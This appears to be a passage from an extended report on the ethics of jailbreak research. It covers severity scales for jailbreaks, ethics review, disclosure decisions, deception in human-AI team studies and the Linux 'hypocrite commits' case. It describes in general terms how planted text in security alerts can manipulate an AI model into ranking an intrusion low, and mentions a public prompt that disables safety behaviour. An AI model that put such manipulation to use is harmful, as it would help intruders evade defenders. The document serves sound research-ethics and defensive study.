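Developers have begun to grade jailbreaks in bands, which requires less precision than multiplying probabilities. In July 2026, after a dispute with the US government over a reported jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It runs from CJS-0, which means informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which means critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores:

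- Capability gain is how far one successful use takes an attacker beyond existing tools and information. The top score is for output at the level of a domain expert, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score drops if the model mixes good output with bad and the attacker needs expertise to sort them.
- Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack that the same technique works on. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores zero.
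- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack, assuming that they already have the recipe. The relevant skill is in handling language models, not in hacking.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the recipe. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, can score zero.

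If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. Assessors can assign a higher one if, for example, the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or no repair is likely soon.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two examples from opposite ends of the company's scale for rating jailbreaks. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a database attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

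Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021, to show how the capability gain from a jailbreak depends on the baseline of what other tools can already do. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have produced a large gain. The same jailbreak would produce no gain today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

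Anthropic's scale rates a jailbreak as more severe if anybody can look it up, because more people can use it. In the inequality, such a jailbreak has a high q, so publishing it again adds little. Both are right, because the scale helps a developer decide how urgently to repair the flaw, while the inequality helps a researcher estimate what difference a paper would make. A researcher who reads "CJS-4" as "do not publish" could suppress discussion of a prompt that is already widely available. Conversely, a secret jailbreak may have a modest rating because it is secret, and publishing it would raise the rating. It therefore makes sense to score a jailbreak twice, once as it stands and once as if the paper were already out.

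The analyst-team lab would struggle to do either. The jailbreak's capability gain is uncertain, since it makes an assistant help hide an intrusion, and intruders have other ways to hide. Its breadth is still unknown. Its discoverability is easier to judge. People with no background in attacking models found the wording during a pilot by varying a few sentences, so an intruder could presumably find it too. That ease of discovery would raise the CJS score, but it would also raise q and so reduce the harm that publication adds.

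### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Its scope includes cyber jailbreaks. The framework has four components, each scored from 0 to 3. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and, according to Tom's Hardware, advises against relying on the framework before then.

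| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | Attacks about as capable as those of a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target, with no way to adapt it | At least two unrelated kinds of attack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A knowledgeable person has to steer it throughout | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
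| Ease of discovery | Heavy spending, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Under the Forum's proposal, a jailbreak's severity depends on capability gain and scope, and its likelihood depends on ease of deployment and discovery. The two scores combine into a rating from low to critical. The components and the moving baseline closely match those in Anthropic's proposal. Tom's Hardware calls the two proposals strikingly similar and suggests that Anthropic may have contributed to the Forum's, though it has no confirmation.

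Anthropic's draft and the Forum's framework differ mainly in how capability gain limits the result. Under the draft, a zero for capability gain ends the scoring, but above zero an assessor can always raise the level. Under the framework, capability gain sets a minimum and a maximum for the other scores. This stops a trivial jailbreak from getting an alarming rating merely because it is popular, but it also makes the rating depend more on the component that is hardest to measure.

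A jailbreak that completely unlocks a mediocre model might fit both the top score for capability gain, 3, and the score of 0. It could restore everything the model could do without safeguards, yet offer nothing beyond existing tools. Presumably the 0 takes priority, given the framework's purpose, but the final version should make that explicit.

The Forum adds that a jailbreak scored zero can still do harm, and that somebody should deal with the flaw through ordinary channels, such as the platform's policies or standard cybersecurity ratings. Readers could more easily take Anthropic's word "informational" to mean that nobody needs to do anything.

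*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published in June by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, came before both scales. It proposed judging jailbreaks by universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. "Unlocks" is close to capability gain. "Depth" records whether a jailbreak survives only one exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out with some independence. The developers' scales don't rate depth separately, but it seems worth keeping, because a bypass that fails after one reply might produce a paragraph of bad advice, while one that persists could let a model carry out an entire attack. CNAS also distinguishes between publishing a technique and publishing the prompt itself. This is useful to a researcher because a description of a technique may let only skilled people reproduce the jailbreak.

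### Objections to the scales

Developers have an interest in low ratings, and they helped to write both scales. Anthropic drafted its version with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and the Forum is an association of the companies whose products it would rate. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers gain by understating severity, since they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, published in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, argues that a scale owned by the companies it evaluates will have the same credibility problem as a software vendor that scores its own flaws. The newsletter's author would prefer that an independent body do this work, but he is a founding member of the rival project he recommends.

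A scale can be sound even if a developer was involved in making it. Developers know their systems, and a published rubric at least lets outsiders dispute a score, which they can't do with a private one. But the rule in Anthropic's draft that assessors can't lower the calculated level offers only limited protection. An assessor can still set the capability gain too low, and a zero there removes every other factor from consideration. An outside check would do the most good when the capability gain is scored.

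A second problem is Anthropic's emphasis on whether a jailbreak helps experts as well as novices. A jailbreak that turns 10,000 unskilled people into mediocre criminals may score low on capability gain because it does not help experts, but it could easily do more damage than one that makes ten experts slightly faster. The axes for ease of weaponisation and discoverability account for some of this damage, but only if a low capability gain has not already ended the scoring or capped the rating.

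Both scales also rate a technique largely without regard to where someone uses it. Resilient Cyber compares a customer-service chatbot with a model that can act on its own inside a company's live systems, where the same jailbreak would be an emergency rather than a nuisance. Microsoft accounts for that difference by rating incidents by their consequences, as Kumari describes in *Explained*. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) had already argued that tests of a model's technical ability need to be combined with operational factors and an analysis of impact. Leaving out the setting is a serious omission for human-AI teams, because whether an assistant's bad ranking hides a break-in depends on how far down the list the analysts look, and a score for the wording can't include that.

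Ordinary software security has had the same trouble with severity scores. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), on which Anthropic modelled its proposal, rates the severity of each software flaw from 0 to 10. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. It also reports that the US government's cybersecurity agency has replaced repair deadlines based on CVSS with a method that takes more of the circumstances into account. Developers could reasonably use a jailbreak scale to decide what to look at first, but the score alone is a poor basis for a researcher's decision about whether to publish.

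The moving baseline can mislead when a capability becomes common without anyone having learned to defend against it. It gives a sensible answer in the Log4Shell example because defenders caught up. The flaw is public, scanners look for it, and a repair exists. But suppose five companies' models, once jailbroken, all give the same effective help with a devastating attack. An assessor who takes the jailbreaks one at a time could score each at zero, because each is no better than the other four. Yet together they make a grave capability freely available, and fixing all five would take it away. A developer could even use a competitor's carelessness to argue that a jailbreak of its own model doesn't count.

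Before it wrote its framework, the Forum had already called the choice of a baseline an open question that might benefit from a common approach across the industry, in *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). Its members use a different kind of measure elsewhere. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that developers set capability thresholds and add safeguards when a system that crosses one could enable serious harm without them. A jailbreak rating could similarly report how dangerous the unlocked capability is, and separately how far it exceeds the substitutes. A researcher deciding whether to publish mainly needs the second figure. A developer deciding whether to fix the flaw should also consider the first, because if other models have the same dangerous flaw, all of them need repair.

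## Who reviews the research and by what ethical standard

A severity score doesn't determine whether a lab should do the research at all, and the people who calculate it usually have a stake in the result, because researchers want to publish and developers want a low rating. An outside university ethics board may check their judgement before the work starts, and a conference committee may check it after the work ends. Both draw on principles that computer-security researchers borrowed from medicine and psychology.

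### The four principles of the Menlo Report

The Belmont Report of 1979 set out three principles for research on human beings in the United States: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues (2012), in *The Menlo Report*, adapted them to research on computers and networks and added a fourth, respect for law and public interest. They also ask whether a study could harm humans, rather than whether it has human subjects, so researchers also have to protect people who have never heard of the study.

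Respect for persons requires that people take part voluntarily and know what the study involves. It also requires respect for people the study affects but does not target. In jailbreak research, the first requirement protects an experiment's participants, and the second protects people such as the other customers of a live assistant that a lab is attacking.

Beneficence means avoiding harm and systematically weighing probable harms against probable benefits. *The Menlo Report* lists malicious actors among the stakeholders because they also read published research, and a researcher has to consider whether the harm they could do with a result would outweigh its value. Only benefits to society count, so adding a publication to a student's CV doesn't count. Researchers should also prepare for unlikely disasters. For instance, a lab that stores a working jailbreak should have a list of people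 to notify if it leaks.

Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly and not choosing targets for convenience. A lab that attacks a small company's assistant only because the account is cheap would not meet this standard. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues also apply the principle to publication. When researchers announce a flaw, the developer may bear the burden, and attackers may gain more than users, at least at first, because they may exploit the flaw before anyone can fix it.

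Respect for law and public interest means checking the relevant law, being open about methods and results, and being accountable. Openness can conflict with beneficence, since the most transparent jailbreak paper would include the prompt. A lab can ease the conflict by reporting how it found the bypass, how often it worked, and what it withheld and why, but some readers will still be unable to check the result.

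Conflicts like this may be why some researchers find the principles hard to use. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) studied ethics at the four leading computer-security conferences by analysing 99 calls for papers and interviewing 20 researchers, half of them senior. Interviewees described *The Menlo Report* as not very "actionable", and none of the four conferences mentioned it in a call for papers until 2022, ten years after it appeared.

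### What a university ethics board can miss

University ethics boards, which Americans call institutional review boards, exist to protect human subjects. US regulations define a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains data by intervening or interacting with them, or obtains identifiable private information. A researcher who only types prompts into a model has no such subject. The board could properly decide that the project is outside its remit, even if it is likely to produce a method for harming strangers. When a board does review a study, under the same regulations it should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the findings among the risks.

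The analyst-team study has human subjects, so a review board would rightly ask how the lab recruits the analysts and whether it can justify deceiving them. But the board would have little reason to ask who else might use the wording that manipulates the assistant.

Review boards can also fail to recognise that a study involves human subjects. Researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted vulnerable code to Linux, the open-source operating system, to test whether such an attack could succeed. The developers who maintain Linux had not consented. According to Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023), in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, neither the researchers nor their board recognised this as research on people. The team withdrew its paper, which a leading conference had already accepted, after Linux developers and other researchers objected. The case is uncomfortably close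 to the analyst-team study, since both test whether the people who guard a system notice sabotage. However, the analysts have volunteered for an experiment and work on a test network.

An ethics board's approval is neither sufficient nor always necessary for research to be ethical. Many countries have no such boards, and a project without participants may have nothing to submit to one, but its researchers can still reason carefully about the harm they might do. A lab with participants still needs whatever approval its university or the law requires.

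### What conferences ask

Three of the four leading security conferences have a research ethics committee. In the usual procedure, according to Hantke and colleagues, a reviewer flags a paper, one or two committee members examine it and question its authors, and the committee makes a recommendation. The conference chairs make the final decision.

The most detailed policy belongs to USENIX, an association that runs one of the four conferences. It made a discussion of ethics mandatory for 2025, which caught many authors off guard. Hantke and colleagues report that the conference rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because the ethics section was missing. For 2026, USENIX required an appendix of up to a page and published guidelines for writing it. By default, authors work through four steps, which the analyst-team lab could follow like this:

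1. Name the stakeholders, meaning everyone the research may affect, including the research team and society at large. The lab's list would contain the analysts, their employers, the doctoral student, the developers whose models the wording defeats, and the organisations that rely on those models.
2. Assess the effects on each of them, both from the research and from its publication. Violating someone's rights counts as a harm even if that person loses nothing tangible, so deceiving an analyst counts even if she never minds.
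3. Reduce the harms, and state which ones remain. The lab can replay recorded rankings, but it should admit that the wording in its files could leak.
4. Justify the decision to do the research and, separately, the decision to publish it. The lab may have good reason to run the experiment and no good reason to print the wording.

The separation in the last step is the most useful part of the policy for jailbreak research, because it stops authors from assuming that a well-run study should automatically be published. The guidelines also tell authors not to choose a conclusion and then look for an ethical argument to support it, and not to justify their work by pointing to an earlier paper that did something similar. They state that the most ethical course is sometimes not to do the research, or not to publish it.

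For its 2027 conference, USENIX no longer requires the appendix, though it strongly encourages authors to include one and refers them to the 2026 guidelines. The organisers expect established methods to need little ethical analysis and want to save the effort for new or substantial risks. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every submission and can reject a paper on ethical grounds. One argument for the change is that several people Hantke and colleagues interviewed warned that too many rules would lead to mere compliance, with authors having language models write their ethics sections. But the change depends on authors recognising that their own work is risky. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) suggests that ethics discussions in the field often fall short because authors are unaware of the possible consequences of their work, and those authors are the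 most likely to skip an optional appendix.

Machine-learning conferences, where much jailbreak research appears, tend to use a different format. NeurIPS, one of the largest, had authors complete a checklist in 2025. They had to state whether their paper discussed both harmful and beneficial effects on society, whether it described safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, and whether a board had approved any research on human subjects. They answered yes, no or not applicable and briefly justified each answer. The checklist is quicker than a stakeholder analysis and addresses some of the same issues. But a single jailbreak prompt isn't a model and is hardly a dataset, so an author could mark the safeguards question "not applicable" without breaking the rules.

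Under either format, a conference reviews the work after it is done, when the bypass already exists. USENIX also lets authors post a preprint while their paper is under review, so anyone may be able to read a prompt before the committee objects to it. Hantke and colleagues mention two proposals for earlier review. Researchers could register their plans in advance, as they do in medicine, or several institutions could share a review board. Either would suit jailbreak research better than review after the work is done, provided that at least one reviewer understands the attacks.

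### When consequences and rights disagree

Reviewers who have all the facts may still disagree about whether a project is ethical. Kohno and colleagues, two computer-security researchers and a moral philosopher, think some of these disagreements last because committee members use different moral frameworks without realising it. A consequentialist chooses the decision with the greatest net benefit, while a deontologist asks what people owe one another and what rights they have. *The Menlo Report* includes both approaches, since its principle of beneficence is mostly about consequences and its principle of respect for persons is mostly about rights.

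Kohno and colleagues invented several dilemmas to show how the two can conflict, and they work through one in a short article for USENIX. A company makes the only implant of its kind, which extends a patient's life by ten years on average. The company goes bankrupt while about 85,000 people in the United States are using the device, and doctors keep implanting the remaining stock. Researchers then discover a flaw that could seriously harm patients if exploited. Nobody can patch the device, but the researchers somehow know that nobody will ever attack it, even if they announce the flaw. The announcement would also teach the industry nothing new. The researchers must decide whether to tell anyone.

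If we judge by consequences, they should keep quiet. Some patients would have the implant removed or refuse to get one, and would die sooner. Others would keep it and live in fear. If 1% (an invented figure) of the American patients had it removed and each lost the full ten years, they would lose 8,500 years of life in total and be no safer. A small real risk of attack wouldn't obviously change the answer, because a patient who had the implant removed would give up about ten years to avoid a slight chance of losing them.

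Under an ethical standard based on duties and rights, the researchers should disclose the flaw. Patients have a right to informed consent and to make decisions about their own bodies, and a patient who doesn't know about the flaw can't exercise those rights. The choice is hers even if the researchers are sure she would choose badly. Kohno and colleagues make the case harder by stipulating that most patients would have preferred not to know. A person can give up a right to information, but the researchers can't ask her whether she wants to without revealing the flaw.

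Kohno and colleagues informally polled people on a version of this case, and opinions were split. They don't say which answer is right, and they note that real researchers would have more than two options. Those researchers could, for instance, hand the decision to the US Food and Drug Administration, which could work with doctors on a message that informs patients without frightening them.

The analyst-team lab faces a similar conflict because its wording also defeats assistants that other security teams use. An early public warning might show intruders where to look, so a consequentialist may want to wait for a fix. But those teams rely on the assistants and have a claim to know that an outsider can manipulate these tools. The lab can again take a middle way by warning people that text hidden in an alert may change the alert's ranking, without revealing the wording. This would give intruders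 little help, but the teams would know enough to start checking further down the list.

Rights can also count against something that looks harmless. The student's test on other developers' models cost almost nothing and showed that the problem was widespread, so its consequences were probably good. But those developers had not agreed to it, and their terms may forbid it. Under the USENIX guidelines, researchers who test live services without consent should consider the cost to the provider and the effects on its other users, and look for alternatives. If the test breaks the provider's terms, the researchers should at least have weighed the risks and concluded that breaking them was appropriate. The student did none of this, because nobody had planned the test.

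### How authors justify their work

In *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, Happe and Cito (2025) looked at how authors in a neighbouring field defend research that attackers could use. They selected 16 papers, describing 15 prototypes, in which language models try to break into computer systems as a paid security tester would. They found the papers by tracing references in recent surveys back to two early papers, then searching for later work that cited either one. Each researcher read the papers and noted recurring themes. The two then agreed on a common set of themes and reread the papers using it.

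Thirteen of the 15 prototypes came with some mention of ethics, and a single paper mentioned an ethics board. Every paper gave the same basic motive, that security testing is valuable but expensive and that language models might make it cheaper. Two-thirds offered a further justification:

| Justification | How many gave it |
|---|---|
| It helps defenders prepare | 60% |
| The prototype is not sophisticated enough for real use | 20% |
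| It continues earlier research or traditional security tools | 2 papers |
| Attackers already use language models | 2 papers |
| It gives defenders or decision-makers transparency | 2 papers |

Just over half of the papers described how they had isolated their test environment. Happe and Cito point out that isolation typically protects the researchers' own systems, but not necessarily anyone else. Helping defenders was by far the most common justification, yet only three papers gave advice on detecting such attacks or suggested repairs.

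Some ethics statements are also hard to reconcile with the results. Singer and colleagues reported that language models using their tool completed a multistage attack in five of ten test environments and partly succeeded in nine. In their ethics section, they played down the danger by saying that the tool had only a few attack capabilities. Authors have reason to make a tool sound powerful in the results and weak in the ethics section, so a reviewer should compare the two.

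The study is small, and its counts sometimes switch between papers and prototypes, so a figure could be off by one. Happe and Cito wrote three of the 16 papers themselves and openly favour releasing such tools. They studied what authors wrote, which may differ from what the authors thought about, and the study is not directly about jailbreaks. Still, jailbreak researchers often use the same defence, that attackers would find the method anyway and defenders should see it first.

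For any particular method, the claim that attackers would have found it anyway is a guess. Two of the papers cited evidence that attackers already use language models, but that doesn't settle the question. It also matters when attackers would have found the method. If they would have found it in a year, publishing it now lets them use it for that year, or until the developer fixes it, if that is sooner.

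Even when it is true that attackers may discover a jailbreak independently, this supports less than authors want it to. It is a good reason to find the jailbreak and report it, but a much weaker reason to publish it. The USENIX guidelines start from the same premise and conclude that researchers should promptly tell whoever can fix the flaw.

The argument that the harm would have happened anyway is more persuasive to a consequentialist than to someone who thinks in terms of duties. For a consequentialist, such harm isn't an effect of publication, so the argument works as far as the facts support it. On a duty-based view, a researcher isn't entitled to leak a hospital's records today because they would have leaked sooner or later, and a lab isn't entitled to expose people to an attack without their consent because somebody else would have done it.

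### Sharing responsibility

Research teams have supervisors, employers and funders, and each may assume that another has considered the risk. It makes more sense to hold each party responsible for what it knows and can control.

The researchers know most about the bypass. *The Menlo Report* makes them responsible for bringing plausible risks to light rather than leaving this to outside reviewers. It judges their conduct against that of a reasonable researcher with the knowledge and skill the community expects. In the analyst-team study, a psychologist may not know how to judge a jailbreak, but she can be expected to notice that she has one and to ask someone who does.

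The supervisor controls what the student works on and often whether the student graduates. USENIX expects teams to account for such differences in power and to show that their most junior members could make decisions that were right for them. A student who tested the other models from a personal account may lose that account, while the supervisor gets a stronger paper. A supervisor who encouraged the test or knowingly let it continue is at least as responsible for it as the student.

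The university and the funder know the research in less detail but can act before it begins. A university can provide secure storage, legal advice and a reviewer with the technical expertise that its ethics board lacks. A funder can ask how a lab will handle any bypass it finds, and withhold money until it gets an answer. The conference has the least control, because it can refuse a paper only after the experiment is done.

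The developer sold the flawed product and is usually the only party that can fix it. It is responsible for its safeguards whether or not anyone publishes a way around them. But a developer's carelessness doesn't excuse a researcher's, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided. An attacker who uses a published jailbreak to break into a hospital's computers is fully to blame for the break-in. The researcher who published it may still have been reckless, and the developer who ignored a report may have been negligent.

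Intentions mostly affect how harshly to judge a researcher whose work causes harm. Someone who publishes a jailbreak to get it fixed deserves less blame than someone who publishes it to cause damage, even if the same harm follows. But good intentions don't reduce the care a researcher owes to others, which depends on what a reasonable researcher could have foreseen. If they did, the people most convinced of their own good motives would have to take the fewest precautions.

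USENIX draws a similar line between unexpected and foreseen harm. Under its guidelines, a team whose research does unexpected harm should acknowledge it, document it and do what it can to put it right. USENIX considers it unethical to foresee a possible harm, go ahead anyway, and then write advice for others on how to avoid it. This rule makes sense only alongside the guidelines' other requirements, as a rule against ignoring a risk that the team could have reduced or that the benefits didn't justify. Taken literally, it would rule out almost all security research, since nearly every project has some foreseeable risk. The analyst-team lab already knows that its wording works on several companies' models, so if it printed the wording and somebody used it, the lab could not claim that the misuse was unexpected.

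## What researchers owe the people in and around a team study

A lab that follows the USENIX guidelines first identifies everyone its research may affect. For a study of a human-AI team, that includes the participants, the staff who write and read attacks, the colleagues who rely on the system being tested, and outsiders unaware of the project. Normally only the participants sign a consent form, though the others may bear much of the risk.

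### Consent, deception and debriefing

Informed consent means that a person agrees to take part after learning what the study involves. Texas State University's *Research Ethics* reprints the ethics code of the American Psychological Association (APA), under which psychologists tell people the purpose of the research, how long it will take and what participants will do. They also explain that people may decline or leave partway through, and the consequences of doing so. Knowing the consequences is especially important to an analyst whose manager suggested the study, because she may suspect that refusing will count against her.

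Stating the study's purpose is awkward for the analyst-team lab because analysts who know it is about manipulated assistants will look for manipulation. The lab will then measure how alert they are after a warning. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of warned analysts notice a bad ranking and 30% of unwarned ones do. A lab that tested only the warned group would report a detection rate more than twice that of an ordinary shift. Warned analysts may also distrust sound rankings, so the lab should count false alarms as well as correct detections.

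Defiance College's *Institutional Review Board Materials* sets out when the APA code permits deception. The study's likely scientific, educational or applied value must justify the deception, and researchers must have no effective, feasible way to do the study without it. Researchers may not deceive participants about research that can reasonably be expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, preferably when each participant finishes and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data.

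The lab has many options between full disclosure and lying. It could tell analysts that the assistant's rankings may be wrong and that the lab will explain some parts of the study only at the end. An analyst then knows that the lab is withholding something and can refuse to take part for that reason. Telling her that the assistant had passed every test would be much harder to defend. But even the warning is slightly misleading, because most people who hear that a tool makes mistakes will think of random ones, whereas an intruder chooses which alerts to bury. The lab should therefore treat the warning as deception and debrief people accordingly.

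In a debriefing, researchers explain the study's real purpose after collecting the data and try to correct any misconceptions. Under one definition in Athabasca University's *Principle H*, they should also remove any harmful effects of the deception. According to Athabasca University's *Principle E*, complaints to ethics committees are infrequent, but the most common involve "intensely negative reactions to being purposely misled". The small number of complaints is only mildly reassuring, since people can feel humiliated without complaining.

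The right to withdraw data partly makes up for incomplete consent at the start, because a participant can decide again once she knows what the lab left out. Withdrawals can also bias the results. If 20 of 40 analysts miss the manipulation and ten of them withdraw out of embarrassment, the detection rate among the remaining 30 rises from 50% to 67%. The lab can't refuse withdrawals to avoid this bias, but it can report how many people withdrew so that readers know the rate may be too high.

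### Two experiments with a misleading AI

The drone experiments by Baker and colleagues show how much researchers can still measure when they give participants a general warning. The researchers recruited 20 people and analysed data from 17, with a mean age of 24. Each participant wore a virtual-reality headset showing the view from a drone and had to decide whether objects on the ground were targets. A marker over each object showed the AI's classification, red for a target and blue for a non-target. Participants had two and a half seconds to respond, then rated their confidence. Half of the blocks took place in dim light, which made the objects harder to tell apart. The marker was sometimes the wrong colour, and the reported accuracies imply that this happened in roughly one in six dim-light trials.

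The second experiment in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) compared two assistants in dim light. One gave its opinion instantly and was right 78% of the time. The other took about 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

| Assistant | Average person, wrong cue | Simulated team of eight, wrong cue | Simulated team of eight, correct cue |
|---|---|---|---|
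| First experiment | 43.5% | 42.6% | 99.0% |
| Second experiment, fast | 50.2% | 74.1% | 99.0% |
| Second experiment, slow | 61.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Nobody in either experiment worked in a team. Baker and colleagues combined people's individual answers afterwards in every possible group, including all 24,310 groups of eight. They used a majority vote to get the team figures in the first experiment but gave faster answers more weight in the second, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly. The 11.7 million simulated decisions are also weaker evidence than they sound, because they all come from the same 17 people.

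Still, the first experiment suggests that a second analyst may not catch what the first one misses. Majority voting helps when people make different mistakes, but here they all saw the same wrong colour and tended to make the same mistake, so a group of eight did no better than one person. Confidence wasn't much of a guide either. When the AI was wrong and participants rated their confidence as very high, they were right only about 58% of the time. The researchers also recorded brain activity and used a program to classify each object as a target or not from the recordings. Simulated teams of eight that used only the program's classifications were right 68.3% of the time, while teams that combined them with people's own answers reached 63.2% at best.

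Baker and colleagues conclude from the second experiment that the timing of the AI's advice determines how a team fails. But the slow assistant was also more reliable, so the experiment can't separate the effects of speed and reliability. Testing a fast assistant with 90% accuracy would have helped to separate them.

The experimenters truthfully told participants that the marker was there to help, that the AI was not perfect, and that they should make the final judgement themselves. Participants gave written consent, the UK Ministry of Defence's research ethics committee had given a favourable opinion, and the researchers paid and debriefed everyone. Neither paper reports what the debriefing covered, whether participants learned that the experimenters had arranged the AI's errors, or whether they could withdraw their data. Any paper like this should state whether participants could withdraw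 their data, because the files contain brain recordings and the results of tests of impulsiveness and risk-taking, and a defence laboratory funded the work.

The two papers also report the same number of participants, the same ages to two decimal places and the same ethics reference, so the same people may have done both experiments. If they did, a frank debriefing after the first would have made them more suspicious in the second. A lab that plans several experiments with the same people has to choose between debriefing them promptly and keeping them naive. The APA code favours prompt debriefing, so the lab would do better to recruit new people for each experiment.

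People who knew the AI was imperfect still followed it when it was wrong, often enough to do worse than a coin toss. So warning participants in the analyst-team lab about possible errors need not ruin the measurement. Neither experiment had an unwarned group, so we don't know how much the warning helped. Security analysts also have minutes, sometimes hours, to decide, while the drone operators had seconds, so an experienced analyst may react much more strongly to the same warning.

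### The people who write and read the attacks

Somebody has to write the attacks and read the answers. In the analyst-team study, the doctoral student reads little worse than advice on hiding an intrusion. Other projects involve much nastier material, such as FAR.AI's study, in which people checked a sample of answers to requests about weapons and cyberattacks. A project on abuse or self-harm could be even harder to read. Some people will find this material distressing, and others will get used to it and may then misjudge how serious an answer is.

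The APA's rule against deceiving participants about research likely to cause severe emotional distress doesn't cover staff, but it would be odd for a lab to take more care of a volunteer who comes in for two hours than of a student who spends a year on the project. The lab should at least describe the material before anyone agrees to work with it, and let people switch to other work without giving a reason. Someone other than the supervisor should handle requests to switch, because a student who depends on the supervisor for a degree may prefer to keep quiet.

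Reducing the amount people have to read also helps. Software can grade most of the answers, and people can check a random sample for grading mistakes. If a lab reads a quarter as many answers, its margin of error only doubles, which is good enough for many purposes. With harmless stand-ins, people don't have to read anything unpleasant. For example, a test of whether a planted instruction can change a ranking doesn't need an instruction about something terrible.

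Secrecy makes the work lonelier. A student who has agreed not to discuss an unreported bypass can't easily tell friends why she had a bad week, so the lab should name someone she can talk to who knows about the project. She may also need protection from public anger. Three University of Minnesota researchers who ran an experiment on Linux's developers wrote in their apology that it had caused a great deal of anger toward them and their university. A supervisor who approves a risky design should expect to answer for it publicly rather than leave that to a junior author.

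### Colleagues who rely on the system

In the Minnesota experiment, researchers tested Linux maintainers, the developers who review proposed code changes (patches), during their regular work. In August 2020, the researchers used two false names to send maintainers patches that looked like minor repairs but were meant to introduce flaws. They wanted to know whether such "hypocrite commits" would get through review.

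The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board investigated in 2021. Kangjie Lu, one of the researchers, confirmed almost all of its findings in his reply, *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Lu, 2021). The study consisted of four patches, and maintainers caught the three that were flawed. The researchers had intended the fourth to be flawed too, but they misunderstood how part of Linux works and wrote a valid change. They asked about it only after a maintainer had accepted it into the code.

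In the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the researchers defended their aims but apologised for their method. They said they had wanted to improve the review of patches, had added no vulnerabilities to Linux, and had reported their conclusions to the community before submitting the paper. They hadn't asked the maintainers for permission because the maintainers would then have been "on the lookout". The analyst-team lab faces the same problem, because asking for consent could alert the people it is studying.

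The board objected most strongly to the waste of reviewers' time. One maintainer, thinking the sender was obviously a junior contributor, had tried to teach him how to fix a patch that the researchers already knew was bad. Some readers of LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), a post on a Linux news site, thought the outrage was overdone. One pointed out that his employer sends staff fake phishing emails without asking each of them first. Another replied that somebody senior authorises those emails, and that staff accept such monitoring when they take the job. A third, who had been among the first to complain about the paper, wrote that wasting people's time without their consent is a harm, and that any exception needs close oversight by an independent committee.

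The comparison with phishing tests is fair up to a point, but the study lacked permission. Someone responsible for Linux could have agreed to a test at an unannounced time and made sure that no flawed patch went any further. In their letter to the conference withdrawing the paper, Wu and Lu (2021) came to much the same view, that researchers should first get community leaders to approve the aims and methods of such a study. If the leaders had refused, the study should not have gone ahead. Even their permission would have covered only the security test, just as an employer can authorise a phishing test but can't consent on an employee's behalf to becoming a research subject.

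The damage spread well beyond the reviewers of four patches. In April 2021, the same group sent Linux new, poor-quality patches. The researchers said these were honest work from a different project, and the board's report doesn't dispute this, but many developers assumed the trickery had started again. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, asked the community to stop accepting patches from the university, and developers re-reviewed its earlier contributions. They found 349 of the 435 changes correct and 39 in need of repair, and the other 47 were mostly obsolete or already fixed. According to slides from a talk at Kernel Recipes (2025), a Linux conference, 95 developers took part in the review.

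Finding 39 mistakes did some good, but this was a bad way to find them. Kroah-Hartman chose how to respond, and one LWN reader blamed him for creating the extra work by overreacting. But a team that sends disguised sabotage should expect people to question everything else it has sent. The burden also fell on developers who had never dealt with the researchers, and on honest contributors from the same university, who came under suspicion.

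Despite the trouble it caused, the experiment provided very little evidence about whether sabotage would work. Three failures in three attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate of more than 60%. The researchers had even described the valid patch as incorrect in their paper, for reasons the board could not work out. Researchers who plan to deceive people should use a sample large enough to answer their question. Otherwise, the study fails the APA's condition about value, regardless of consent.

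Wu and Lu said they withdrew the paper because they did not want to benefit from an improperly conducted study or have others copy its method. Their group had already begun asking the maintainers who answered the patches for consent to reveal the email exchanges, and it published a full account the day after the withdrawal. This was a sensible way to finish, since the people affected learned what had happened and the researchers got no publication out of it.

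### Outsiders

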